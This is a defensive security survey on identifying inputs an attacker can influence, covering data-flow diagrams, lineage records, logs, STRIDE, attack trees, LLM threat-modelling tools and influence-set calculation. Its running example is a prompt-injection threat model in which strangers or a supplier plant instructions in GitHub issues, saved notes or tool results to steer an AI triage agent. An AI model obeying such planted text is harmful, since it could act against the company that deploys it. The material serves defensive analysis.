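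Students scored an average of 4.79 out of 9 for correct answers without the diagram and 6.75 with it, a 41% increase (p = 0.0025). They took about the same time in both conditions. They improved most when naming all the services to which a particular service sent data. Their average score on that task doubled, and it was the only one of the six tasks on which the improvement was statistically significant by itself.

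The result is relevant because finding connections is a large part of finding inputs, but none of the six tasks required students to work out who could write a piece of data. Students had to identify a port number, a library and the outgoing connections, and determine whether those connections used encryption, which services checked authorisation and which service handled it. An automatic tool had also added extensive notes about security features to the diagrams, with links to the lines of code that proved them. The experiment therefore supports giving novices a well-annotated diagram, but is weaker evidence for giving them a sketch from a workshop.

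The diagrams didn't help students justify their answers. Their average score for pointing to the right code was 2.71 out of 9 with a diagram and 3.08 without, a difference that could easily be chance. Students who used the links to the code in most tasks scored about four times as high on this measure as those who used them less. But students chose whether to use the links, so those who used them more may have been more careful to begin with.

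Schneider and colleagues point out that if a connection in a data-flow diagram has no note about encryption, the reader can't tell whether the connection is unencrypted or nobody checked. The same would be true of a missing note about who can write to a data store, so this ambiguity would affect a search for inputs an attacker can influence.

*Contextualisation of Data Flow Diagrams for security analysis* (Faily, Scandariato and colleagues, 2020) proposes leaving the data-flow diagram unchanged and reading it alongside other models. The accompanying software links each process in the diagram to a task that people perform, each task to a persona (a fictional but typical user), and each persona's role to any attacker who might fill it.

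They tested this on a model of a fictional water company, adapted from a real British one. A technician called Barry updates the software on remote stations that monitor and control equipment such as pumps. The model also contains an attacker called "Unintentional Barry", who means no harm but is short of time and wants to get the job done. When data flows from a person to a process, the software flags it as tainted if three conditions hold:

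- someone in the task has the same role as an attacker;
- that attacker is in a hurry and motivated by productivity;
- the task is demanding or conflicts with the person's own goals.

The software flagged four of the five sequences of flows because Barry might make a mistake. It also flagged an outgoing alarm because nobody had planned for the alarm not being sent.

This is consistent with the argument from the two deployments. The researchers found tainted flows without changing the DFD, but they used facts about Barry's role, workload and motives that all came from the other models and that somebody had to research. Maintainers could do the same for the triage agent by keeping one diagram for both deployments and recording separately who fills the role of "issue author" in each.

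The pilot is weak evidence that the method finds more than an ordinary review would. It covered one attacker, one task and seven data flows, and nobody compared its results with those of an analyst who had only the DFD. It dealt with honest mistakes rather than malicious insiders, although Faily and colleagues say the check could be extended to cover them. They admit small teams may lack the resources for the research needed to maintain the extra models.

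Schneider and colleagues argue against leaving data-flow diagrams unannotated, on the grounds that annotations didn't make the diagrams harder to use in their experiment. Either approach can work for finding inputs an attacker can influence, as long as someone establishes who has access and keeps that information up to date.

### Lineage records

A data-flow diagram shows the routes data can take, whereas a lineage record follows one particular piece of data. W3C's *PROV-DM* (2013) is a standard format for such records. It has three basic types: entities, such as a file or a web page; activities, such as editing or publishing; and agents, such as people, organisations or software, which bear some responsibility for what happened. *PROV-AGENT* (2025) extends the format to workflows run by AI agents.

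Suppose that the triage agent read issue 214 on Tuesday and saved the note "crashes on start-up usually come from the old installer". A lineage record could contain:

| Relation in PROV | What it records |
|---|---|
| Used | Tuesday's run read issue 214 |
| WasGeneratedBy | Tuesday's run produced the note |
| WasDerivedFrom | The note draws on issue 214 |
| WasAttributedTo | A particular GitHub account is responsible for issue 214 |

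As with Agent-BOM, an analyst could trace a suspicious note back to its origin, in this case the account that opened the issue.

A lineage record identifies who produced something, but not who else could have changed it. Suppose a senior maintainer wrote an agent's instruction file in March and nobody has edited it since. The record correctly attributes the file to her. But if 200 employees can edit the repository, any of them could rewrite the file tomorrow, and the record lists none of the others.

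W3C explains that the names of relations in its PROV format are in the past tense because they express what happened, "as opposed to what may or will happen". The standard defines "influence" as a capacity to have an effect, but only through relations such as use, generation and attribution. An employee who could edit a file but never has would have no such relation to it.

W3C also says that provenance helps people decide what to trust. It does help them judge whether the named author is reliable. But a reader who saw the senior maintainer's name in the instruction file's provenance record might wrongly conclude that nobody else could influence the file.

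Deciding what counts as an origin also takes judgement. In W3C's example, an artist mixes paint but never applies it, so the painting does not derive from that paint. The standard leaves others to determine when one thing derives from another. If the triage agent read five issues before saving its note, a person or program must decide which of them contributed to it. If another customer had pushed an issue out of the agent's queue, that issue would not be among the five, even though its absence might have changed the note.

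### Logs

Logs can be much more detailed. A log of the triage agent might hold every prompt, file, tool call, result and saved note from each run. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reviews 71 works on recording and explaining what AI agents do. It distinguishes links that the software can record directly, such as "this run read that issue", from links that somebody has to infer, such as "the agent proposed this change because of that issue".

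To test whether the issue influenced the proposed change, an analyst might run the agent again without the issue and see whether it still proposes the change. The log alone can't show what would have happened otherwise. The model's own account of its reasoning isn't conclusive either, since a model may cite a passage it didn't use or act on a saved note it never mentions.

Even a perfect account of cause and effect would cover only what people had done. Suppose the public repository is new and, in its first week, the same employees open the same issues there as in the private one. The two deployments would then have matching logs, inventories and diagrams, even though a stranger could open an issue only in the public repository.

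A log therefore identifies the minimum set of people who could write to an input. Everyone who wrote an issue last week could do so at the time, but others who wrote nothing may have had the same permission. Keeping logs for longer will usually reveal more writers, but it cannot rule out a first attack by someone who has not yet used their access.

Someone may also be able to alter the log. Wang, Zhang and colleagues found no mention of signed logs, or of ways to detect later changes, in the descriptions of the recording systems they reviewed. They don't claim their review is exhaustive, and some systems may have protections that the descriptions leave out. If the triage agent can write to the folder that holds its logs, a stranger who steers the agent might be able to remove the evidence. The maintainers would then need to ask who can write to the logs, as they do for the instruction file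 and the notes.

Logs are still useful for checking the maintainers' beliefs about access. If they think only twelve employees can open issues in the private repository, one genuine entry showing that a thirteenth account opened an issue proves them wrong.

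## How threat modelling finds inputs at trust boundaries

Threat modelling is the structured analysis of a representation of a system to find what could go wrong and what to do about it. It is a natural time to ask who can write each input. As Abi-Antoun and colleagues explain, it is based on the assumption that nobody can attack a system without supplying it with data or otherwise interacting with it.

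### The four questions

Adam Shostack, who led threat modelling work at Microsoft, reduces the process to four questions, which Yskout, Heyman and colleagues (2020), in *Threat modeling*, summarise:

1. What is the system, and how does it work?
2. What can go wrong?
3. How will the team deal with each problem?
4. Was the analysis thorough enough?

Yskout and colleagues also describe how threat modelling works in practice, based on 20 projects that the Belgian firm Toreon ran for nine customers between 2014 and 2019. A typical project involved about ten people, including business owners, architects and developers. They sketched a data-flow diagram on a whiteboard, and an expert finished it alone. The group then met again to look for threats, the expert analysed and ranked them, and everyone reviewed the result. Toreon's experts worked an average of about 69 hours on each project. The meetings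 were lively and sometimes chaotic, and people overlooked parts of the system, which is one reason the expert went over everything again afterwards.

### A session on an ordinary script

Suppose that the company handled its issues with a plain script before it had a triage agent. When somebody opens an issue, the script:

- prints the title to a log, using a shell command;
- picks a label from a rules file in the repository, where one line might say that "crash" in the title means "bug";
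- looks for an error code in the body and asks the supplier's lookup service what it means;
- saves the explanation in a cache file, so that it doesn't have to ask again;
- posts the explanation as a comment.

The maintainers first state the attacker model, in this case the outsider with a free GitHub account. They can repeat the exercise later with the supplier or an employee as the attacker.

Next, the maintainers draw the diagram and mark the trust boundaries. People use these lines to mean conflicting things, so the maintainers label each one with the control that enforces it and whom that control lets through. Between GitHub users and the script, the control is the repository's permission to open issues, which everybody has. Between the lookup service and the script, it is an encrypted connection, which shows that an answer came from the supplier's server but not whether the answer is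 trustworthy. Another line separates people who can change files in the repository from people who can't.

They then list every flow that crosses a trust boundary. It helps to list the individual fields in each flow. Abi-Antoun and colleagues note that someone drawing a diagram can combine many items under one label, such as "Logon Information" for a username, a password and a server name. That keeps the diagram readable, but the label "issue data" would hide that this script sends the title to a shell and the error code to another company.

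For each flow, the maintainers follow the arrow back to the person or organisation that controls the source. Anyone with an account can control the title. The explanation of an error code comes from the supplier, and perhaps from whoever contributes to the supplier's database. If the maintainers can't find out who controls a source, they write down their assumption.

The cache file is easy to miss because the script both writes and reads it, so neither flow crosses a boundary. But the file contains the supplier's text, stored under codes that strangers chose. The maintainers therefore need to check where the contents of every data store came from, even if the store is well inside the system.

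The session might produce this table:

| Input | Who can write it | Where it goes | Assumption made |
|---|---|---|---|
| Issue title | Anyone with a GitHub account | Shell command, label rules | The shell treats the title as data |
| Error code | Anyone with a GitHub account | Lookup service, cache file | The script accepts only letters and digits |
| Explanation of the code | The supplier | Public comment, cache file | Only the supplier's staff can edit its database |
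| Cache file | The script, with text from the supplier and codes from strangers | Later comments | No other program can write to the folder |
| Rules file | Employees who can change the repository | Choice of label | The list of people with access is up to date |

Teams tend to skip the last column. Van Landuyt and Joosen (2021) note in *A descriptive study of assumptions in STRIDE security threat modeling* that in practice people leave their assumptions implicit. Yskout and colleagues found that repeating the whole process was often the only practical way to update a threat model, and they consider a record of its assumptions essential for making updates quicker. If the company later lets contractors edit the repository, the table shows that somebody has to look at the rules file again.

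### What STRIDE adds

The maintainers could brainstorm answers to "What can go wrong?" STRIDE, which Microsoft introduced around 1999, provides six threat types as prompts. The definitions below follow *A descriptive study of Microsoft's threat modeling technique*, by Scandariato, Wuyts and Joosen.

| Threat type | Meaning | Where to look for it | Example in the script |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | Somebody successfully impersonates a legitimate user or program | External entities, processes | An impostor's server answers instead of the lookup service |
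| Tampering | An attacker illegitimately modifies data or other resources | Data flows, data stores, processes | An intruder edits the cache file |
| Repudiation | A user can deny having done something | External entities, processes | An employee denies changing a label rule |
| Information disclosure | An attacker obtains private information | Data flows, data stores, processes | The log reveals a password |
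| Denial of service | An attacker makes a resource unavailable | Data flows, data stores, processes | A flood of issues uses up the daily quota of lookups |
| Elevation of privilege | An attacker gains access that the system normally protects | Processes | A crafted title runs as a command |

Tampering is the most useful of these for finding inputs, because a tampering threat identifies some data and a way to change it. Spoofing adds parties that could write an input. For example, an impostor posing as the lookup service could write the explanations that otherwise only the supplier can write. Denial of service matters when the script behaves differently if an input is missing, because an attacker can then influence the script by withholding that input.

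Information disclosure is about what leaks out of the system, and repudiation is about proving who did what, so neither adds an input to the list by itself. Elevation of privilege is usually the result of a malicious input, but an attacker who gains privileges can probably write to more places, so the maintainers would have to recheck the "who can write it" column.

Read strictly, neither spoofing nor tampering covers the most obvious input that an attacker can influence in this system, an issue opened by a stranger. Someone who opens an issue under her own name isn't impersonating anyone, and she isn't illegitimately modifying anything, because the repository invites people to open issues. The maintainers would probably still notice this input under elevation of privilege, when they asked how somebody could make the script run a command, but that relies on them thinking of a specific harm.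 It seems safer to list the flows and who can write to each first, then use STRIDE to work out what could go wrong with them.

Analysts can apply the six types in two ways. With STRIDE per element, they check each part of the diagram for the types that apply to it. The cache file is a data store, so they would consider tampering, information disclosure and denial of service. With STRIDE per interaction, they check each interaction between two connected parts, such as "issue author sends issue to script", using a longer table.

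The per-interaction version takes the sender into account, which should help analysts ask who controls it. But its table points to tampering less often. In *Two architectural threat analysis techniques compared*, Tuma and Scandariato (2018) calculate that tampering makes up 15% of the mappings in the per-element version and 4% in the per-interaction version. When an external entity passes input to a process, as when a stranger opens an issue, the per-interaction guidance suggests spoofing and repudiation.

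STRIDE can produce many threats. In Scandariato and colleagues' study, a full analysis of a diagram with about 14 elements would have produced 214 on average. Microsoft's documentation therefore allows "reduction", in which an analyst treats several elements of the same type as one. This is reasonable for a threat such as eavesdropping, which may apply equally to every unencrypted connection, but risky when the analyst needs to know who can write the data. For example, the issue title and the supplier's explanation are both data flows into the same script, and merging them would hide that they have different writers.

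### Starting from a goal or from the data

An attack tree starts from the attacker's goal, which is its root, instead of from the diagram. Below the root are sub-goals, joined by AND if the attacker needs all of them and by OR if any one is enough. The leaves are specific techniques. *ThreatForest* (2026) describes a tool that generates such trees from a project's source code.

For the script, a small tree might look like this:

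- Goal: run a command on the company's build server
  - OR: get the shell to run text from an issue
    - AND: open an issue
    - AND: find a place where the script treats the title as code
  - OR: change the script itself
    - OR: steal a maintainer's account
    - OR: get a malicious change approved

The tree includes the issue title and shows that it is dangerous only in combination with a flaw in the script. It also includes an input missing from the table, since anyone who proposes a change to the script is writing content for a maintainer to read and approve. But this tree would never lead to the rules file, because somebody would have to think of a different goal to find it, such as getting reports of a security flaw labelled as spam.

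PASTA, the Process for Attack Simulation and Threat Analysis, has seven stages. It begins with business objectives and technical scope, then breaks down the application and analyses threats and weaknesses, and ends with attack modelling and an assessment of impact. A team using it on the script would ask early what the company stood to lose, and might settle on the credentials for publishing its software. Breaking down the application could uncover the same flows as the session above. The team would then presumably spend most of its time on the title, which could expose those credentials, and very little on labels.

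There is some evidence for putting risk first. *Finding security threats that matter*, by Tuma, Sandberg and colleagues, compared STRIDE with eSTRIDE, a variant that adds an analysis of valuable assets and works through scenarios instead of elements. The study covered 15 participants at two automotive companies. At each company, one team used STRIDE and another used eSTRIDE on the same system. Participants found the same number of threats in a given time with either technique, but those using eSTRIDE found twice as many high-priority ones. That is a good reason to use eSTRIDE when time is short, though with four teams the result is fairly tentative. eSTRIDE helps less with building a complete list of inputs, because a scenario about the credentials might never involve the rules file.

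In SP 800-154, a 2016 draft guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), threat modelling starts with the data. The analyst chooses some data and records where it may be stored, sent, processed, entered and output, what protection it needs, and which people and processes can access it. The analyst then selects the attack vectors to consider, describes the controls against them and analyses the result.

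This approach suits the cache file well. If the maintainers chose that file, they would have to write down who has access to it, whereas a session about boundaries might skip it. The weakness is that people generally choose data they want to protect, like passwords and customer records, and the title of a stranger's bug report isn't that sort of data. If the maintainers chose the publishing credentials instead, the title would come up only if somebody thought of it as an attack vector.

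### How much people find

Scandariato and colleagues measured the precision and recall of STRIDE with 57 master's students over three years. Precision is the share of reported threats that are real, and recall is the share of real threats that are reported. In the first two years, 41 of the students worked in ten teams on a publishing system for newspapers. On average, a team reported 21.1 correct threats and 4.9 incorrect ones, and overlooked 38.7. Average precision was 0.81 and average recall was 0.36.

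Teams varied widely around the average, with one finding 53 of 55 threats and another finding 8 of 60. In the third year, the remaining 16 students analysed a version of the system that had login and access controls. Their average precision was 0.76 and their recall was 0.31.

Recall was low even though the students were working from a checklist, Microsoft's published threat catalogue. The researchers counted a threat as overlooked if it was in the catalogue, applied to the system, and didn't appear in the team's report. They didn't count threats missing from the catalogue, so recall against everything an attacker could do may have been even lower.

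The students didn't find the method hard, and they didn't seem to realise how much they had missed. Teams that spent longer didn't find more threats. The teams overlooked more denial-of-service threats than any other kind, missing nearly three for every one they found. This suggests that teams may also struggle to spot inputs that an attacker could withhold.

Tuma and Scandariato then compared the two versions of STRIDE in a study where 110 students, in 27 teams, analysed a home monitoring system. Average recall was 0.62 for STRIDE-per-element and 0.49 for STRIDE-per-interaction, a statistically significant difference (p = 0.028). Precision was about 0.6 for both. These figures aren't directly comparable with those from the earlier study, which used an older version of the method.

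Teams in the study were more likely to be right about flows that crossed a trust boundary, and more likely to report false threats to processes and data stores. They also identified more real threats from outsiders than from insiders. Trust boundaries therefore seem to direct people's attention to the right places, but people do worst with inputs like the cache file and the rules file. Most teams wrote down few assumptions, if any.

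*A replication of a controlled experiment with two STRIDE variants* (Mbaka and Tuma, 2022) repeated the comparison with 45 students. They had about two hours instead of the original experiment's four, and worked in smaller teams, nearly all of them pairs. Precision was only 0.40 for the per-element version and 0.43 for the per-interaction version, which was not a significant difference. Two teams didn't report a single correct threat. Mbaka and Tuma didn't count overlooked threats, so nobody has yet confirmed that the per-element version finds more threats.

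All three experiments used students, and experienced analysts may well do better. But students are a plausible stand-in for practitioners. Scandariato and colleagues gave theirs seven and a half hours of lectures, and cite a report that most practitioners at Microsoft had at most two hours of training in threat modelling.

### Threat models written by language models

Language models seem well suited to applying a checklist, since people find the work tedious and skip much of it. The models' results so far depend heavily on how researchers score them.

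*A comparative benchmark study of LLM-based threat elicitation tools* (Mollaeefar, Raciti and colleagues, 2025) compared 56 threat models from six tools with the work of human threat modellers. The generated threats somewhat resembled the human ones, but the tools performed poorly overall and were worst at finding threats that take an expert to spot. How the tools prompted the model mattered about as much as the model's reasoning ability.

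An earlier paper, *ThreatModeling-LLM* (2024), reported recall on banking systems below 0.30 for three tools and above 0.70 for its own. Those scores partly measure whether a tool picked the right codes from a NIST catalogue of security controls, which is a different task from identifying a threat.

Adamov, Fucci and colleagues (2026), in *Validating Threat Modeling Results with the Help of Vulnerable Test Applications*, point out that an expert's list can also be incomplete. They tested two tools on two deliberately vulnerable applications with 70 known flaws between them. The tools were ThreMoLIA, which the researchers built and which runs on GPT-5, and Microsoft's Threat Modeling Tool, which applies fixed rules. Both received an architecture diagram, a data-flow diagram and descriptions. For each flaw, an expert then judged whether at least one reported threat described it or the condition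 that made it exploitable.

ThreMoLIA covered 65 of the 70 flaws and Microsoft's tool covered 39. Three of the flaws that Microsoft's tool missed show what is at stake for finding inputs:

- In cross-site scripting, text from an attacker runs as code in another visitor's browser.
- In server-side request forgery, a user supplies an address and the server contacts it.
- In an insecure direct object reference, a user changes a record number and gets somebody else's record.

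In each case the attacker chooses a value that the program trusts too much. Microsoft's tool also missed all ten flaws in the banking application's AI customer support.

The result is encouraging, but there are several reasons to discount it. The researchers built the winning tool, and they didn't count false alarms, so a tool that listed every conceivable threat would have scored 100%. ThreMoLIA's total also includes its best result on the banking application, which came from merging the output of two prompts. Given only the diagram, it covered 46 of that application's 63 flaws, against 35 for Microsoft's tool. GPT-5 may also have seen these public applications in training. Adamov and colleagues renamed them to reduce that risk, but a model could still recognise a familiar design. *ACSE-Eval* (2025), which introduces a benchmark for threat modelling of cloud systems, raises a similar concern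 that memorisation can pass for understanding in many security tests.

Other evaluations provide little evidence about missed threats. For *Auspex* (2025), experts reviewed generated threat models and rated their agreement with statements such as that the tool improved the experience of threat modelling. They mostly agreed, but a reader can approve of every threat listed without noticing that others are missing. *LLMs' Suitability for Network Security* (2025) asked five models to assign STRIDE types to 5G network threats that had already been found, so it didn't test whether the models could find threats themselves. The best accuracy was 72%.

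A language model is therefore worth using as an additional reader of the diagram, but somebody still has to look up the repository's permissions.

### When an unlisted input counts as safe

Teams often distrust the inputs that a threat model lists and trust all others. If the threat model has low recall, most of the harm comes from the inputs it missed, because the team trusts them even though an attacker can influence them.

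Suppose a system has 40 inputs and an attacker can influence 20 of them. A team with the recall and precision of Scandariato's students would flag about nine inputs, seven correctly and two incorrectly. Although most of its warnings would be correct, the team would assume the other 31 inputs were safe when an attacker could influence 13 of them, or about 42%.

This is only an illustration, because the studies counted threats, not inputs. A team's recall for inputs could be higher than 0.36, because one input can be exposed to several threats, and a team that misses one threat may still catch the input through another. Recall could also be lower for inputs such as the cache file, given where Tuma and Scandariato's teams made their mistakes.

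Wrongly trusting an input can also do much more harm than wrongly distrusting one. If the maintainers wrongly trust the issue title, a stranger may be able to run commands on their server, whereas wrongly distrusting the rules file only wastes an afternoon on adding a check.

Running the analysis again has limited value. On the banking application, ThreMoLIA's better single prompt missed nine flaws, and merging in the output of another prompt recovered only four of them. Two analyses by the same model or the same team are likely to miss the same flaws, so their agreement is weak evidence that nothing is missing. It would probably help more to have someone take a different starting point, such as drawing an attack tree after the first group has worked through the diagram.

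The maintainers should also require a reason that somebody can check before they call an input safe, such as "Only employees can edit the rules file, according to the repository's settings on 3 March". If an input never came up in the session, they have no such reason and should list it as unknown.

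## Working out who can write to each input

In a threat modelling session, the maintainers can fill in the "who can write it" column for an issue title by checking the repository's settings. An input like the saved notes is harder, because text can pass through other files and programs before it gets there. Tracing those paths reliably requires a calculation, which builds on a formal definition of the places where data enters.

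### The attack surface

A system's attack surface is the set of ways in which an attacker can get into it and cause damage. Michael Howard of Microsoft introduced the idea informally, and early measurements of Windows relied on a list of 20 features that attackers had often used in the past. Manadhata, Kaynar and Wing (2007), in *A Formal Model for A System's Attack Surface*, replaced the list with a definition that doesn't depend on expert knowledge of past attacks. Their attack surface has three parts:

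- the entry points and exit points, which are the methods (named pieces of the program's code) that receive data from outside or send data out;
- the channels through which outsiders connect, such as network sockets;
- the "untrusted data items", which are files, cookies, database records and other lasting data that the system reads or writes.

A method is a direct entry point if an outside caller passes it data, if it calls another system and gets an answer back, or if it reads stored data. A method is an indirect entry point if it receives data from any other entry point, direct or indirect, no matter how many steps the data has taken through the program. In the triage agent's software, the code that fetches an issue, the code that calls the error-code tool and the code that opens the notes file are all direct entry points. The code that assembles the resulting data into the model's context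 is an indirect entry point.

Reading a file counts as receiving input because the attacker and the system don't need to be connected at the same time. In the formal model, the attacker and the system share a data store. If the attacker writes a file to it on Monday and the system reads the file on Friday, the attacker's data has entered the system. A team that listed only its network connections would miss this input.

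The definition is very broad, though. A stored item counts as untrusted if the system reads or writes it, whether or not the attacker has permission to change it. The model also contains only one user, the attacker. Under this definition, the triage agent's instruction file and notes are both untrusted data items, in the public repository and in the private one.

Permissions are considered only afterwards, when each method, channel and data item gets a score equal to the damage an attacker could do with it divided by the effort of obtaining the necessary access rights. Manadhata, Karabulut and Wing, in *Measuring the Attack Surfaces of Enterprise Software*, applied this scoring to three versions of a service made by the software company SAP. In one example, a method scores 73 if every role on SAP's platform can call it and about 4 if only the platform's own components can. The service's total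 rose from 4,649 to 4,687 and then to 5,298 as SAP added features, even though SAP had removed public access to one interface in the last version.

Totals like these are useful for comparing versions of a program, but they don't show who can write to each input. The tool's detailed output helps more, since it lists each entry point with its sources of data and its access level. But the only access levels are "public" and "internal", and the triage agent's maintainers need to tell a stranger from a supplier.

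Finding all the entry points can also be hard. Manadhata and colleagues measured two file-transfer servers and found the direct entry points by searching for methods that called standard input functions. They couldn't find a tool to identify the indirect ones, so they had to watch the servers run to see which files each one used.

### Calculating the influence set

To calculate an input's influence set (everyone who could affect it, directly or indirectly), the maintainers need two things. The first is W(x), the parties with direct write access to each item x, which should include anyone who can create, edit, replace or delete it. They also need a list of flows, showing which items' content ends up in which others. The influence set I(x) is then the smallest solution of:

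I(x) = W(x) ∪ (the union of I(y) over every y that flows into x)

The symbol ∪ means the sets are combined, so the parties who can influence x are those who can write to it and those who can influence anything that flows into it. An input is attacker-influenceable if its influence set contains an attacker from the attacker model.

Choosing the smallest solution matters when content flows in a circle. The triage agent both reads and writes its notes, so the influence sets of the notes and the context depend on each other. If the company's caterers were added to both sets, the equations would still hold, because the caterers' presence in each set would account for their presence in the other. The smallest solution leaves them out, since they can't write anything that reaches the notes or the context.

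To find this solution, the maintainers start each item's influence set with only the parties who can write to it directly. They then go through the items repeatedly, adding to each item's set the previous pass's sets for everything that flows into it. The sets can only grow and the number of parties is limited, so eventually a pass changes nothing and the calculation is finished.

For the triage agent in the public repository, take three parties: outsiders (O), meaning anyone with a GitHub account; employees who can change the repository (E); and the tool's supplier (S). A supplier's employee who opens an issue acts as an outsider. Suppose the notes are in the repository, where only employees and the agent can edit them, and every Friday a separate run of the agent reads only the notes to write a summary of the week's crashes.

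| Item | What flows into it | Direct write access | Pass 1 | Pass 2 | Pass 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Issue text | Nothing | O, E | O, E | O, E | O, E |
| Instruction file | Nothing | E | E | E | E |
| Tool description and results | Nothing | S | S | S | S |
| Context when handling an issue | All of the above, and the notes | Nobody | O, E, S | O, E, S | O, E, S |
| Saved notes | Context when handling an issue | E | E | O, E, S | O, E, S |
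| Context on Friday | Saved notes | Nobody | E | E | O, E, S |

Outsiders can't write to the notes directly, but they can influence them through the agent. In the first pass, their influence reaches the agent's context, because the agent reads their issues. In the second, it reaches the notes, because the agent writes notes after reading issues. In the third, it reaches the Friday run, and a fourth pass would change nothing.

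Maintainers would be most likely to get the Friday result wrong. A stranger who got an instruction into the notes on Tuesday could influence that run, even though it never opens an issue and every file it reads is inside the company's own repository. Someone who overlooked this might reasonably give the run more permissions than the agent that deals with strangers, for example to email the whole engineering team.

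The calculation depends on a complete list of flows, and the table leaves out two. The agent chooses which error code to look up, so the context also flows into the tool's results. The stranger can therefore select which of the supplier's explanations comes back, though not write it. The agent's comments also appear under the issue, where a later run may read them. Adding both flows would put all three parties in the influence sets for the tool's results and the issue text. The other rows would stay the same, but in a system with more files, omitting a flow could make the calculation miss an attacker entirely.

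For the private repository, assuming that the twelve employees who can open issues can also change its files, the only change to the starting column is that outsiders are removed from the issue text. After the first pass, employees and the supplier can write to the context. The supplier reaches the notes in the second pass and the Friday run in the third. Outsiders can't write to any of these inputs, so an attacker who is a stranger with a GitHub account can't influence them. Making the repository private gives no protection against the supplier, though, because the tool's description and results still go straight into the context.

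That answer assumes each repository has its own notes. If the company let both agents share one file so they could learn from each other, text from a stranger's issue could pass from the public agent's context into the shared notes, and from there into the private agent's context. A review of the private repository's permissions alone wouldn't find the problem, because nobody would have changed them.

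An influence set shows who has a route to an input but not how much control they have over it. A stranger may be able to put a whole paragraph into the notes or only a single word, and the calculation treats both alike. It also assumes that a program or model passes on the influence of everything it reads. Taint analysis of the code can sometimes show that a program doesn't pass on the influence of some of its inputs.

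### When a check removes a party

A check placed on a flow can keep a party out of the next influence set. Suppose the software lets the agent save each note only as an error code from the supplier's published list and one of four labels, "installer", "network", "display" or "other". A stranger can no longer get a sentence into the file. The maintainers could then remove outsiders from the notes' influence set, but only if several conditions hold.

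Every value that passes the check has to be acceptable no matter who chose it. A stranger who opens fifty false reports can still fill the notes with "installer". The maintainers may decide that this doesn't matter if people read the Friday summary only out of interest. But if the company uses the summary to decide which release to withdraw, outsiders belong in the influence set after all.

The check also has to cover every route. If the agent has a general tool for editing files, it could write to the notes without going through the check. The check also fails if someone can change the content after it is checked but before it is used, a common flaw called time-of-check-to-time-of-use. For example, a maintainer might approve an issue for the agent to read, and the stranger might then edit it before the agent opens it.

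Finally, the party must not be able to influence the check. The check's code and its list of permitted values are also inputs, with their own influence sets. Here the supplier publishes the list of error codes, so it could add a "code" that reads like an instruction to the agent. The check therefore can't remove the supplier from the notes' influence set, though it might remove outsiders.

Some common controls, such as an encrypted connection to the supplier, don't constrain content. A length limit restricts only how much an attacker can write. Asking another language model whether an issue looks malicious may well stop some attacks, but that model also reads the stranger's text, so the stranger can influence its answer.

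Human approval is harder to judge. The triage agent can propose changes to the repository, which contains the agent's own instruction file. If it could merge them itself, outsiders would enter that file's influence set and could then affect all of the agent's instructions. Requiring a maintainer's approval is a real check if the maintainer reads each proposal carefully, but probably not if they approve thirty a day at a glance.

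Computer scientists have studied these questions since the 1970s through integrity models, sets of rules for keeping untrustworthy data away from important programs. Under the strict form of the Biba model, a program may not read data less trustworthy than itself, so the triage agent could not read issues. The Clark-Wilson model is more practical because it lets a trusted program accept untrusted data, provided the program either turns it into valid data or rejects it.

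Clark-Wilson also requires a mathematical proof that the programs behave correctly (formal verification). According to Shankar's *Toward Automated Information Flow Integrity Verification for Security Critical Applications*, this is so burdensome that most widely used systems have never been formally verified. The paper proposes a weaker version, CW-Lite, that needs less filtering and that automated tools can check. The tools found several configuration errors in the default Linux security policies for OpenSSH, a remote login program, and vsftpd, a file-transfer server. Without the formal proof, somebody still has to judge whether each filter does what its author intended.

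### Reading write access from a system's own policies

On an operating system, software can read much of W(x) from file permissions. The usual Linux permissions are discretionary, meaning that a file's owner can change them. Many systems add mandatory rules that ordinary users and programs can't change. Chen, Li and Mao built VulSAN, a tool that translates such rules into logic programs and finds the paths by which an attacker could take over a machine. They used it to compare SELinux and AppArmor, two systems of mandatory rules for Linux.

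Policies record what each program may do, but an analyst still has to decide which programs to treat as adversaries. Vijayakumar, Schiffman and Jaeger (2012), in *Integrity Walls*, proposed a way to decide this separately for each program. A program has no choice but to trust anyone who could take it over trivially. That covers two groups:

- those who can modify the files that the program executes, including its libraries;
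- those who can modify the kernel, the core of the operating system.

Everyone else counts as an adversary. The same rule is a sensible starting point for the triage agent. If employees can rewrite the agent's code, there is little point in protecting the agent from what they write in the notes. A supplier whose tool runs on its own servers can't rewrite that code, so the maintainers should treat the supplier as an adversary.

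The *Integrity Walls* software runs inside the Linux kernel and monitors running programs. When a program opens a file or other resource that one of its adversaries can modify, the software records exactly where in the program this happened. Vijayakumar and colleagues ran it on all the programs in the desktop version of Ubuntu 10.04 Linux. They found previously unknown vulnerabilities in the web browser GNU IceCat and in a graphical display start-up script that had been available since 2006.

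Because the method observes real behaviour, it doesn't report files that a program is allowed to open but never does. But it can miss a file that the program opens only in unusual situations. A related tool, STING, goes further and tests whether programs defend themselves when an attacker interferes with file names. Vijayakumar, Schiffman and Jaeger (2012) report that it found 21 previously unknown vulnerabilities in programs on the Linux editions Ubuntu and Fedora.

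### PolyScope

Lee, Enck and colleagues, in *PolyScope*, adapted this approach to Android phones, where several kinds of permission interact and manufacturers add their own software. The tool works in four steps:

1. Identify each program's adversaries. PolyScope uses the integrity wall rule and compares the result with Google's own ranking of Android programs, from untrusted apps up to the most privileged services. A mismatch would mean that the ranking had left out somebody who could take the program over.
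2. Work out which extra permissions could come into play. An app can ask the user for more, and it can also give a victim access to folders that the app owns, in order to lure the victim there.
3. List the "integrity violations". In each of these, an adversary may modify something that a more trusted program may use.
4. Keep those that an adversary could use in an attack. A violation drops out if, for instance, the file is on a read-only part of the phone's storage.

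The researchers ran it on nine fresh installations of Android. The table shows the results for three of them, counted in pairs of a program type and a resource type.

| | Nexus 5X, Android 7 | Pixel 3a, Android 9 | Samsung Galaxy S8, Android 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flows that the policies allow | 204,241 | 156,315 | 259,992 |
| Flows from something an adversary can modify | 167 | 69 | 628 |
| The same, after adding extra permissions | 372 | 1,139 | 4,377 |
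| Of these, usable in some attack | 297 | 927 | 3,736 |

The drop between the first two rows shows how much it helps to know who can write to each input. On the Pixel, an analyst with only a map of data flows would have had more than 150,000 allowed flows to consider, but fewer than one in 2,000 of them came from something an adversary could already modify.

The third row shows the danger of relying on today's permissions. Across the nine phones, the extra permissions raised the number of violations by 122% to 1,550%. Between 14% and 21% of the resulting violations were then excluded because an adversary couldn't use them.

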